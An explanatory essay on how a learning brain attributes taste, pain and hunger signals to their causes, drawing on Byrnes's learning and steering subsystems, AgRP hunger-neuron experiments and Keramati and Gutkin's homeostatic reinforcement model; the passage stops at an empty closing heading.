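# How a learning brain works out what causes pain, pleasure and hunger

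## The problem: innate signals, learned concepts

Animals are born with circuits that detect certain states of the body, such as damaged tissue, a sweet taste or a shortage of food. They have to learn which things in their surroundings cause these states. A rat has to learn which foods make it ill, and a child has to learn that stoves burn. Both must learn this from experience in which many things happen at once. Neuroscientists, psychologists who study conditioning, and computer scientists who build learning programs have all worked on how this is possible.

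A hungry traveller stops at a market stall and eats a fruit she has never seen before. It tastes sweet at once. Her hunger fades over the next several minutes. Some hours later, when she is back at her lodgings, her stomach begins to hurt.

She would probably suspect the fruit in all three cases, and she might be wrong about the third. Her brain also registered the fruit's colour, its smell, the stall, the companion who talked her into it, the spice the vendor sprinkled on top, and the act of eating. The spice could well have upset her stomach but is a poor explanation for the sweetness, and the companion explains nothing unless he was carrying a stomach bug. Nothing in the pain itself identifies its cause, which may also be a combination, such as the spice on an empty stomach. Six features allow 63 different combinations (2⁶ − 1), not counting anything else that happened that afternoon.

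An *innate signal* is the output of genetically specified circuits and indicates a bodily state or event. The sweetness, the hunger and the stomach pain are all innate signals. Hunger and stomach pain are also part of *interoception*, the sensing and interpretation of the body's internal state. The *world-model* is the brain's learned, predictive representation of the world, the body and its own actions. A *feature* is anything the world-model can represent and treat as a cause of a signal, such as an object, place, flavour or action.

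*Reward* is a signal of how good or bad an outcome is, which the brain uses to train behaviour. It is not the same as felt pleasure. *Value* is a learned prediction of future reward. If the sight of the fruit draws the traveller to the stall the next morning, before she has tasted any, she is acting on that prediction. A *prediction error* is the difference between the signal that arrived and the signal the brain predicted. Her first bite of the fruit produces a large error because she did not expect it to be so sweet. By the twentieth fruit, the taste is just as sweet, but the error is close to zero because her brain now predicts the sweetness.

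### Credit and blame

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier event, or which part of a learning system, deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. The name comes from Minsky's (1961) early survey of artificial intelligence, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed programs that play chess or draughts. Such a program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game but gets only one definite result, a win or a loss, at the end. Minsky asked whether, if there were a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the decisions were independent enough of one another, and that machines built on it were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

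Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to write computer programs 64 instructions long. It generated instructions at random, ran the result, and after each success strengthened the individual instructions that had been in place. It eventually succeeded on some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky argued that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together, so rewarding them one by one misplaces the credit. The traveller's brain makes the same mistake if the cause was the spice on an empty stomach and it blames the spice and the hunger separately.

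The problem has two parts. *Temporal* credit assignment means working out which moment was responsible, such as the bite at noon or the glass of tap water at three. *Structural* credit assignment means working out which of the features or components active at that moment deserves the credit. The two are linked, because a longer delay also means more candidates. If the traveller's brain registered one new feature every ten seconds, a five-hour gap would contain 1,800 features.

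A chess program has one advantage over her because its programmer laid out its parts in advance and can look up where each one is, while nobody laid out the parts of a world-model.

### Learned concepts have no fixed address

The simplest solution would be for genes to specify the wiring, as they do in some cases. For a mouse, an expanding dark blob in the upper visual field often means a diving bird, and a brainstem circuit that detects such blobs connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Why couldn't genes also connect the pain circuits to the concept "this fruit"?

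One reason is that the traveller's ancestors may never have encountered the fruit. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of the smell of one particular tree in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He argues that the smell may be well worth recognising but is far too specific for a hardwired detector to have evolved.

The other reason applies even to things every ancestor met. Byrnes argues in *Inner alignment in the brain* that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns patterns in its input, then patterns among those patterns, and stores each in an essentially random set of neurons. The neurons that stand for a given concept are therefore "not at predetermined locations". Genes can specify that nerve fibres grow from one region to another, but they cannot single out the neurons for "this fruit", because those depend on what the traveller has seen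 in her life and partly on chance. If Byrnes is right, an identical twin who ate the same fruit would store it in different neurons.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* compares the contents of the cortex to a huge number of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". To write an innate rule about fruit, someone would have to know in advance which number stood for fruit.

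Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, borrowing the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. His main concern, as in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, is social feelings, which are a harder case than fruit. Adam Marblestone, writing about Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, describes the shame he would feel at making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No innate circuit represents the concept "scientist", so even the trigger for the shame depends on learned concepts. Sweetness and stomach pain, however, have their own sensors, so the traveller's brain only has to find the cause of the signal.

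The example of the fruit depends less than it might seem on the cortex having no inborn content. Like Byrnes, Ellis and Solms take a strong line on this. Their *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* holds that innate cognitive modules in the neocortex (the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex) are impossible on both developmental and genetic grounds. Some evidence seems to count against this view, since neurons in the visual cortex of animals that have never seen anything still respond selectively to lines at particular angles. But some of that selectivity may itself be a product of early activity, because waves of spontaneous activity sweep the retina before the eyes open, and blocking them disrupts the visual cortex badly. Even if the cortex did contain a few inborn concepts, perhaps for faces or edges, they would not include a fruit that the traveller met for the first time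 at noon.

### The spider, detected twice

The genes can instead build a second, cruder detector at a known place and wire that to the reaction. Byrnes's running example in *Inner alignment in the brain* is the fear of spiders. Besides the visual cortex, humans have a visual system in the midbrain, the superior colliculus. Without needing any concept of a spider, it detects something small and black scuttling across the field of view. It then makes the eyes turn towards the thing, the heart speed up and the body flinch away.

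Meanwhile, the cortex receives the same scene through its own visual system, along with signals of the racing heart and the flinch. It can form a far richer category that includes photographs, cobwebs and the word "spider". A detector of black scuttling things presumably wouldn't respond to any of these. Once the person has learned that spiders go with this reaction, just imagining one can make the heart race. Exposure therapy can weaken this link, and some people then stay calm while they look at a live spider.

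Byrnes has proposed several explanations for the same facts about how a thought comes to set off the bodily reaction. He rejected his first idea within the essay and offered a second. In June 2021 he marked the second as wrong too and pointed readers to a third. His later account relies on trained predictors, circuits that each learn to forecast one innate signal from the state of the world-model.

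Taste, like sight, has two processing systems. A nucleus in the medulla, at the base of the brain, handles innate reactions, and the gustatory cortex handles learning. The argument about addresses explains why one system could not easily do both jobs. A hardwired reaction needs a detector whose location the genes can fix, which a learned category cannot provide, but the animal also needs to recognise thousands of things that no gene anticipated. Byrnes therefore disagrees with people who regard the duplication as clumsy. He mentions David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind*, which uses two sensory systems as a central example of evolution's lack of foresight.

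### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes generalises from the spider to the whole brain, which he divides into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* defines a part as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An empty flash drive fits this definition, and so does the hippocampus, a region important for memory, because the ability to recall is no help until there are memories. The learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed of learning in different regions can all be innate, and arbitrarily complicated, so learning from scratch does not mean starting as a blank slate.

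The parts that meet this definition make up the *learning subsystem*. They include the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum (a large structure deep in the forebrain that receives input from much of the cortex), the amygdala and the cerebellum. By Byrnes's count, the learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It issues innate signals and reactions, and some of those signals train the learning subsystem. In one of Byrnes's examples, the genes might build in a rule that when an animal is undernourished, the steering subsystem produces a sensation of hunger, begins to reward the cortex for getting food, cuts back on growth and fertility, and reduces sensitivity to pain. Nothing in such a rule refers to fruit. The concept of fruit exists only in the learning subsystem, which has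 to learn how fruit relates to hunger.

A "mostly hardwired" circuit can still change with experience. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, and one in the rat that raises its baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. He does not count these as learning from scratch, because each adjusts very few quantities, perhaps only one, while a learning algorithm may adjust millions. He accepts that there could be intermediate cases, but finds that the ones he reads about clearly belong to one kind or the other.

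"Subcortical" is only a rough label for innate circuits, though writers often use it that way. The striatum and most of the amygdala lie beneath the cortical sheet, but on Byrnes's account they learn from scratch. Byrnes himself at first equated "subcortical" with "innate". *Inner alignment in the brain* originally contrasted the neocortex, which learns, with a "subcortex" that included the amygdala and the cerebellum and supplied the training signals. In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, Byrnes recounts how, just after finishing an overview of the brain's computations, he got stuck, read more about the amygdala and the cerebellum, and felt very confused about where they fitted in. A year after publishing the original essay, he added a note to it saying that he now used "hypothalamus & brainstem" instead of "subcortex", and was inclined to group almost everything else with the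 neocortex as the part that learns.

This division is Byrnes's own synthesis, not a consensus in neuroscience, and he says he is not really sure whether his claim about learning from scratch is mainstream or idiosyncratic. Other people have also divided the brain into two parts, often drawing on Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, which holds that evolution stacked a reptilian, a limbic and a modern layer on top of one another. Byrnes rejects that theory outright because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers, but he concedes that it resembles his own.

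The direct evidence that the cortex starts out useless is suggestive at best. If it does, whatever newborns do well must come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, and Byrnes cites developmental researchers who argue that cortical control of movement is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. He also warns that such studies are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, points to a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised circuits there. The survey does not show that the cortex begins with nothing useful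 in it, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

### What a solution has to do

Whichever division of the brain turns out to be correct, any explanation has to account for what happened to the traveller that afternoon. She tasted the sweetness within a second or so of biting the fruit. The pain came hours later, and for it to change how she treats the fruit, something has to connect it to that meal despite everything else she ate, drank and did in between.

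The brain also has to settle on the right feature. The colour, the smell, the stall and the spice were all present on that one occasion, so she couldn't tell from that afternoon alone which one was responsible. More visits would help if she sometimes ate the fruit plain or bought it somewhere else, but an animal may not get many chances to learn about a poison. The choice can be pictured as a contest between many internal models, each with a different candidate cause, but the contest still needs a rule for picking the winner.

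The fruit's value also depends on what her body needs. The fruit is worth more to her before lunch than after it, so a brain that stored one fixed value for "fruit" would be wrong at one of those times.

Finally, what she learned has to apply in situations she has never met. She may find the same fruit as jam at a hotel breakfast, with a different colour and texture and no stall in sight. Or a friend may phone and offer to bring some round. She can't yet see, smell or taste the fruit, so her innate detectors can respond only to whatever her own thoughts can set off.

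## Where hunger, taste and pain signals come from

The traveller's sensations of sweetness, hunger and stomach pain started in different sensors and took partly different routes through her brain. Sweetness has the simplest route. Hunger is the strangest, because in mice the neurons that produce it can become far less active before the animal eats anything.

### Taste

Receptor cells on the tongue respond to sugar, and cranial nerves carry their signals to the medulla. In rodents, according to *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* (2017), fibres run from there to the *parabrachial nucleus*, a relay in the brainstem, and then divide. Some reach the gustatory cortex through the thalamus, and others go to the amygdala and the hypothalamus. In primates, the fibres run directly from the medulla to the thalamus, so the pathway in humans differs a little from that of the mice in most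 of these experiments.

How a mouse reacts to a taste depends on which nerve fibre is active. *Neuroscience of taste* (2024) describes mice that Lee and colleagues engineered so that the fibres for sweetness connected to receptor cells for bitterness, and the other way round. These mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. Activity in a given fibre has the same effect whatever chemical set it off, an arrangement neuroscientists call a *labelled line*. The body constantly replaces its taste receptor cells, and each new cell has to connect to the right kind of fibre.

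Each taste line is an inherited, rough guide to what food contains. *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification* (2019) explains that sweetness usually indicates sugar, umami (the savoury taste) usually indicates amino acids, and sour and bitter tastes often indicate spoiled or poisonous food. The guide can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy.

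Researchers disagree about how far into the brain the innate wiring extends. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* (2021) reports that the sweet and bitter areas of a mouse's gustatory cortex connect to different parts of the amygdala. Experimenters activated these connections using *optogenetics*, a method of making chosen neurons respond to light, while mice drank plain water. Activating the sweet connection made the mice lick more, and activating the bitter one made them lick less. Some researchers conclude that the cortex contains a hardwired map of tastes, which would count against Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch. *The Insula and Taste Learning* (2017) sets out the disagreement and suggests that the stimulation may have spread to neighbouring areas that process pleasantness or signals from the internal organs.

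The same review mentions that mice without normal sweet taste still come to prefer sugar water to plain water, so a signal from somewhere besides the tongue must be able to teach them this preference.

### Pain

Pain begins in *nociceptors*, nerve cells with endings in the skin and internal organs that respond to extreme heat or cold, irritating chemicals, injury and inflammation. Their signals travel along thin fibres to the spinal cord, where other neurons carry them across the cord and up to the thalamus, as *Targeting pain where it CouNts* (2026) describes.

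A second route goes through the parabrachial nucleus, the same relay that handles taste in rodents. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (2023) cites an estimate that in the cat about 6,000 spinal neurons project to the parabrachial nucleus, compared with 1,500 in the tract that runs to the thalamus. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) describes this route as central to the unpleasantness of pain and the urge to act on it. One of its connections lets an animal escape from something harmful without help from higher brain areas. Other connections go to the amygdala, where they help form a memory of the threat, and to the reward system in the midbrain.

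Many of the parabrachial neurons involved contain *calcitonin gene-related peptide*, or CGRP, a small protein that acts as a chemical messenger. *Facilitation of synaptic transmission and pain responses by CGRP in the amygdala* (Han, Adwanikar and colleagues, 2010) reports that their connection to the amygdala is the only source of CGRP there. The neurons respond to much more than pain. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* (2021) lists electric shocks, pinching, heat, itch, bacterial toxins, tumours and lithium chloride, a salt that makes animals feel ill. The neurons matter for many reactions to danger that, as this paper's title states, do not require the peptide.

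CGRP neurons also respond to fullness. *Preclinical models for obesity research* (2016) describes brainstem neurons that reduce appetite partly by exciting the CGRP neurons. The CGRP neurons could have become active whether the traveller had eaten too much, caught a stomach bug or burnt her hand. Their activity is useful for stopping whatever she is doing, but it gives her little information about what to avoid next time. Other routes carry the more specific information she needs for that, such as where it hurts.

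The strength of a pain signal is also an unreliable guide to how harmful its cause is. After an injury, a light touch can hurt. *Pain Perception and Modulation* reports that inactivating the parabrachial neurons that project to the amygdala relieved this extra pain but left the ordinary response to harmful stimuli intact. A study from April 2026, *CGRP receptor-expressing neurons in the central amygdala contributes to injury-induced pain hypersensitivity*, traces part of the effect to the amygdala neurons that receive this input. A brain that assumed every painful touch was harmful would therefore wrongly learn that a bedsheet is harmful when it brushes against sunburned skin. Expectation can alter pain too.

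### Hunger neurons that fall quiet before the meal

Hunger comes from inside the body rather than from receptors on its surface. One important source is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus called *AgRP neurons*, named after the agouti-related protein they release. They become more active when an animal is short of energy, partly in response to hormones such as ghrelin. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and destroying them in an adult mouse makes it stop eating.

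Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, studied what mice learn from the activity of AgRP neurons, which promote hunger. They controlled the neurons directly, so they could change the hunger signal without changing how much energy the mouse had. Mice avoided flavours and places paired with AgRP activity, and came to prefer those paired with its suppression. Activating neurons that promote thirst also produced avoidance. Betley and colleagues concluded that hunger is an unpleasant signal, and that animals learn to like whatever accompanies its decline.

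This would explain how the traveller learned that the fruit relieves hunger. She ate it, her hunger faded, and her brain attributed the relief to the fruit. But her brain would have to wait for the fruit to nourish her, and the activity of AgRP neurons drops before that happens.

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015), Chen, Lin and colleagues recorded the neurons in freely moving mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. After an overnight fast, each mouse received a pellet of ordinary chow. Within five minutes the glow had fallen by 37 per cent on average, and about 96 per cent of the fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Chow had no significant effect on mice that had been free to eat all night.

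The neurons responded to how good the food was and whether the mouse could get at it. Peanut butter reduced their activity by 54 per cent in fasted mice. When the peanut butter was in a container that let the mouse see and smell it but not eat it, activity was down 39 per cent after two minutes. When it was hidden under the cage, where the mouse could only smell it, activity was down 12 per cent after one minute and back to its starting level within eight minutes. When the experimenters removed chow after two minutes, activity recovered more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen.

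Some of this depends on learning. The mice had lived on chow, so their response to it in the first recording may have been learned. Chocolate is a better test because they had never encountered it. They responded the first time it was presented, with a time constant (the time taken for roughly two thirds of the change) of about 40 seconds, which fell to 17 seconds by the fourth presentation. Perhaps they responded the first time because chocolate smells enough like other rich foods for a mouse to recognise it, or because an innate detector responds to something in it.

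It is unclear what teaches a mouse that chow is nourishing. If a fall in AgRP activity makes the mouse like whatever is present at the time, it should learn to like the sight of the pellet, or the hand that put it in the cage. It could also get relief by looking at food without ever eating. The early fall also seems to require the mouse to know already that chow is nourishing, since the neurons distinguish chow from rubber. Chen and colleagues suggest that upstream circuits store a "food memory" that links smells and other cues to nutritional content, but something must have trained that memory.

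One candidate is a later part of the same signal. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) separates a fast, brief fall caused by sensory cues from a slower, lasting one that depends on calories. On this view, the early fall is a forecast and the later one provides a check on it. If the mouse smells food and gets none, its hunger returns. Chen and colleagues propose that this return teaches mice to eat the food they find, because finding it brings only brief relief unless they eat it. The calorie-dependent fall relies on gut signals that arrive some minutes after the bite, so the problem of delay returns.

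The same laboratory soon proposed a different explanation. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, switched on the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour without food present, then switched them off and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after an overnight fast. Just one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and waiting half an hour before offering food weakened the effect only modestly. Thirst neurons had no such after-effect. Hunger neurons thus appear to make food more rewarding for a while after they are switched off. Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, later linked this effect to neuropeptide Y, another messenger that these neurons release.

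The 2016 experiments also changed what the mice liked. Each mouse tried strawberry and orange gels that contained no calories, and on four days it got the flavour it liked less after half an hour of AgRP stimulation. The mice ended up preferring that flavour, even though it gave them no energy.

This seems to contradict Betley and colleagues, whose mice disliked flavours paired with AgRP activity. Timing may explain part of the difference. In the 2016 experiment the flavour came after the activity had stopped, so a mouse could have credited the gel with ending its hunger. Other results are harder to fit to either view. Mice would not press a lever to turn the neurons off, although they should have if the activity were simply unpleasant. They did press a lever to turn the neurons on, but only if food had been present during training. Chen and colleagues infer that the activity has no appeal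 of its own and becomes attractive because it makes food better. Hunger could plausibly be unpleasant while it lasts and also raise the value of the next meal.

AgRP neurons also respond to things other than food. *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice* (2020) reports that their activity rose when experimenters cooled the floor of a cage from 30 to 14°C within a minute. The mouse's fuel reserves can hardly have changed in that time. But cold raises the energy a mouse will soon need, so here too the neurons seem to respond to a need before it arises.

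### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical account of how reward arises from the body's state and needs. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from reward, usually takes the reward as given.

They represent that state as a point H in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates, such as glucose, water or temperature. Each quantity has a *set point*, its ideal level. *Drive* is the distance from the set point:

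D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, while n and m are constants that determine how steeply drive grows with distance. If a meal changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only thing that matters, n = 4 and m = 2, and a meal supplies 4 units of energy. Drive is then the square of the energy shortfall.

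| State of the animal | Shortfall | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Nearly full | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is worth four times as much to the hungry animal as to the nearly full one, and it is punishing for the full one because it pushes that animal past its set point. If the exponents n and m were both 1, the meal would be worth 4 to both the hungry and the nearly full animal, so Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1.

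This choice also means that one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If the hungry animal is also short of 10 units of water, its drive is √(10⁴ + 10⁴), or about 141, and the meal lowers it to √(6⁴ + 10⁴), or about 106. Thirst has cut the meal's reward from 64 to about 35, although the meal and the hunger are the same. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

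They prove that an animal that maximises its total reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time, provided that it *discounts* later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. Without discounting, losses and gains cancel. An animal that starved until its drive reached 100 and then ate until it fell back to zero would lose 100 and gain 100, ending with the same total reward as an animal that had never gone hungry.

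Under the reward formula as it stands, an animal would get no reward until it had digested its food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace K with K̂, the animal's estimate of the food's effect based on taste and smell, so that the reward can arrive with the first mouthful. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals pecked coloured keys for water. Animals that got the water by mouth quickly started pecking a new key, then pecked less as their thirst faded. Those that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never pecked the new key regularly. But when each peck delivered water by both routes, the total amount determined when the animals stopped. This means water could quench thirst by either route but acted as a reward only when it passed through the mouth.

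The estimate can also explain the AgRP recordings. In the model, drive D(H) depends on the actual state of the body, which a pellet on the cage floor doesn't change. AgRP activity falls when the pellet appears, before the mouse eats, so it can't simply be D(H). It behaves more like D(H + K̂), the drive the mouse can expect after eating. The fall is larger for richer food and smaller for food behind a barrier, and activity recovers if someone takes the food away.

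Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the estimate K̂ comes from earlier learning or evolution, and they assume that it is right on average. If reward came only from this estimate, an animal that overrated a food would keep getting a large reward from it and never discover the error. The mice that could not taste sugar still preferred it, which suggests that the nutrients themselves produce a separate signal. That signal could correct the estimate afterwards.

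### Eating without need

People often eat when they aren't hungry, which seems to refute any theory that equates reward with the relief of need. In a UCSF announcement (2015), Zachary Knight, whose laboratory made the AgRP recordings, gives the example of dessert after dinner, which people want because it tastes good, even when they aren't hungry.

Keramati and Gutkin have two replies. The first is that the animal overestimates the food's energy. Saccharin is sweet, and sweetness usually goes with energy, so K̂ is too high. This can explain why saccharin appeals at first, but if the animal can correct its estimate, the appeal should wear off with experience. The reply also doesn't explain why dessert appeals to someone who is already full. Dessert does contain the energy that its taste suggests, so a correct estimate would make eating it a punishment.

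Their other reply is to add a term T for the taste itself:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

T is zero for plain food and positive for very palatable food, whatever the animal's need. Using the numbers above, suppose a diner already at her set point takes bites of one unit each, with T = 5. Taste adds 5 to the reward for each bite, while moving further past the set point subtracts 1 for the first bite, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. The third bite would leave her no better off, so she stops two units over. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an animal with access to very palatable food also settled above its set point, and it ate more in total than one with plain food of the same energy content.

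Keramati and Gutkin added the extra term specifically to fit the facts. They had biological reasons, since opioid signals in the brain affect how much palatable food animals eat, but by adding it they accepted that not all reward is relief of need. The AgRP recordings suggest that palatability and need are hard to separate even in the hunger circuit. In well-fed mice that ignored chow, peanut butter reduced AgRP activity by 24 per cent. *Leptin-activated hypothalamic BNC2 neurons acutely suppress food intake* (2024) found the opposite response in another group of hypothalamic neurons, which suppress appetite. Peanut butter activated these neurons in well-fed mice, while chow had little or no effect.

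### One reward or many signals

With T included, the model combines energy, water, temperature and taste into a single number. This is useful for choosing what to do, because the traveller can walk to only one stall at a time and has to compare a drink with a meal, but it is much less useful for finding causes.

Suppose she is hungry and thirsty, and eats a dry biscuit with a slice of melon. Her brain can't tell from a reward of 35 that the biscuit supplied most of the energy and the melon most of the water. This matters the next morning, when she wakes up thirsty but well fed. If her brain had recorded the two effects separately, it could combine them with her present needs and work out that she wants melon. Keramati and Gutkin's model can do this. Its K̂ has a separate entry for each bodily quantity, and in one version the animal learns to predict these effects and computes the reward only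 when it has to choose. So the brain could learn from the separate effects even if it acts on a single number.

Separate signals also leave the brain with fewer possible causes to consider. If the traveller's brain registered twenty features that afternoon, there would be 1,048,575 possible combinations (2²⁰ − 1). If only four of those features were things she put in her mouth, and her brain is built to look for the causes of sweetness among them, 15 combinations remain. Each signal could also have its own time window for finding causes, about a second for sweetness and several hours for stomach pain. With a combined reward signal, the brain couldn't tell which window to search. A combined signal could even hide both tastes, since a sweet taste and a burning one that arrive together might cancel out.

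The circuits are partly separate and partly mixed. Taste signals stay separate at least as far as the parabrachial nucleus, where *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons* (2022) describes different populations of neurons for appealing and aversive tastes. Hunger and thirst each have their own neurons. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth were poor at learning where to find food, but they performed normally in a water maze and learned to fear a threat as well as other mice did. These mice seem to have lost one teaching signal among several. They may also have cared less about food and so had less reason to remember where it was.

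The CGRP neurons are the best evidence that these signals mix, since they respond to pain, illness and a full stomach. But other routes carry the details, so an animal could use the CGRP neurons to detect that something important has happened and the other routes to work out what. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies Keramati and Gutkin's model to a general reward signal that depends on a specific need. The response of dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in learning from reward, varies with both the taste and the animal's need for salt.

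Even a full set of separate signals would not help the traveller tell whether the fruit or the spice caused her pain, because she swallowed both in the same bite.

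## Competing internal models that each claim a cause

In December 2019 Byrnes proposed that the neocortex works out causes, such as whether the fruit or the spice was to blame, by generating many internal models in parallel that compete with each other. Each model predicts what is happening and what will happen next, including what the animal is about to do. Models that do well gain what he calls "prominence", and the most prominent determine what the animal believes and how it acts.

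### How a model becomes prominent

A model gains prominence if it correctly predicts what the animal will see, hear and feel next. Byrnes thinks most of the information in the world-model comes from testing predictions against the senses, since every waking moment provides a new check. Memories and imagined scenes are also evidence, though probably much weaker evidence than real events.

A model can also gain prominence by predicting innate signals such as hunger, warmth, tiredness and pain. Byrnes calls this credit assignment. In his example, the belief that cookies are yummy amounts to a prediction that eating one will trigger a pleasant signal from the innate circuits. "This fruit is sweet" is the same kind of prediction, and the traveller tests it by taking a bite.

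New models do better if they fit the ones that are already prominent. A new model fits if it changes an established one in only a place or two, or if it contradicts the established one only where that one is vague or uncertain. Byrnes likens this advantage to prior beliefs in Bayesian statistics, although he doubts that the brain literally does the calculation.

The remaining test is how much reward a model predicts. When an animal is hungry, a model in which the animal is about to get up and eat scores higher.

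Byrnes warns against taking the points literally. Some of the tests may act as vetoes, and some may determine which models the brain considers in the first place. An animal needs one plan of action, because it can't walk and sit down at the same time, but lower-ranked models can remain under consideration and move back up as evidence comes in.

Byrnes pictures thousands of small models joined together, perhaps as many as one for each cortical column (a narrow vertical cluster of neurons). They rarely contradict one another because each makes no prediction about most things. When someone tosses you an apple, the models that represent "this is an apple" stay active throughout, while the brain keeps editing or replacing the models that predict how your hand will meet it.

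The idea has several precursors. In a comment on *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes equates his generative models with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "patterns" and says that the writer Kaj Sotala calls some of them "subagents". He also mentions the "society of mind", Minsky's later theory that a mind consists of many simple agents, none intelligent by itself. Minsky's question about how to divide credit for one result among a million decisions applies here too, since thousands of small models may share the credit for one correct prediction.

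Vision provides some indirect evidence that internal models compete. When people see a house with one eye and a face with the other, they mostly see the two alternate and only briefly see a mixture. Competing models can explain this. Neither the house nor the face accounts for everything the eyes detect, and a blend fits badly with the knowledge that two objects can't occupy the same place. But this doesn't show that the brain finds the causes of hunger or pain in the same way.

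### The fruit, the spice and the stall

Suppose the traveller's brain has three models of what caused the sweetness, one for the fruit, one for the spice and one for the stall. Over the next few days she eats the same kind of fruit without spice from another stall, and then spiced nuts from the first stall.

| What she eats | Fruit model | Spice model | Stall model | What she tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
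| Spiced fruit, first stall | sweet | sweet | sweet | sweet |
| Plain fruit, another stall | sweet | no prediction | no prediction | sweet |
| Spiced nuts, first stall | no prediction | sweet | sweet | not sweet |

All three models fit the first meal equally well. The plain fruit supports the fruit model but barely weakens the other two, since they make no prediction about it and sweetness can have more than one cause. Only the nuts count as evidence against those two models.

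Her other knowledge could help her choose between the models sooner. She has eaten many sweet fruits, so the fruit model fits a familiar pattern, while the stall model would require her to believe that a place can sweeten food. She may therefore favour the fruit model from the first bite. She also needs the sensory test to recognise the plain fruit as the same kind before its taste can count as evidence.

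Predicted reward affects what she decides to do. On waking, she could predict that she is about to walk to the stall or that she is about to stay in bed, and whichever prediction wins will come true. If she is hungry, the walk gains points without her having to imagine the whole outing first. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has learned that giving speeches leads to embarrassment. The thought of giving one tomorrow loses points straight away, before he has imagined being embarrassed. The effect also depends on the state of the body. The prospect of feeling cold counts against a plan when someone is chilly and in its favour when they are too hot. Keramati and Gutkin's formula depends on need in the same way, though Byrnes gives no equation.

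The stomach pain is harder to attribute, because a model can predict it without identifying its cause. Suppose that whenever a meal makes the traveller ill, she feels queasy an hour before the pain begins. The queasiness would then predict the pain better than any food does, but it wouldn't be the cause. If her brain judged models only by how well they predicted pain, it would favour the model in which queasiness is the cause.

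A cause differs from a mere sign in that changing it changes the outcome. Byrnes's models can represent this because they include the animal's own actions, as in "if I eat the fruit without the spice, I will be fine". But the animal can test that prediction only by eating the fruit without the spice. If she expects the fruit to hurt her, she will avoid it and never find out that the spice was to blame.

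### Extending a claim to new foods

Byrnes argues that a person can combine her models to predict things she has never experienced. He has never seen a rubber wine glass, but he can imagine one from what he knows about rubber and wine glasses. Similarly, the traveller knows that jam keeps the flavour of its fruit, and she knows how this fruit tastes, so she can expect the jam at the hotel breakfast to be sweet before she opens the jar. Her friend's offer over the phone works in the same way.

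Combining models makes each attribution more useful, but mistakes spread just as easily. If she wrongly blames the fruit for her stomach pain, she will probably avoid the jam as well, and perhaps any fruit that looks similar.

### Why reward must not outvote prediction

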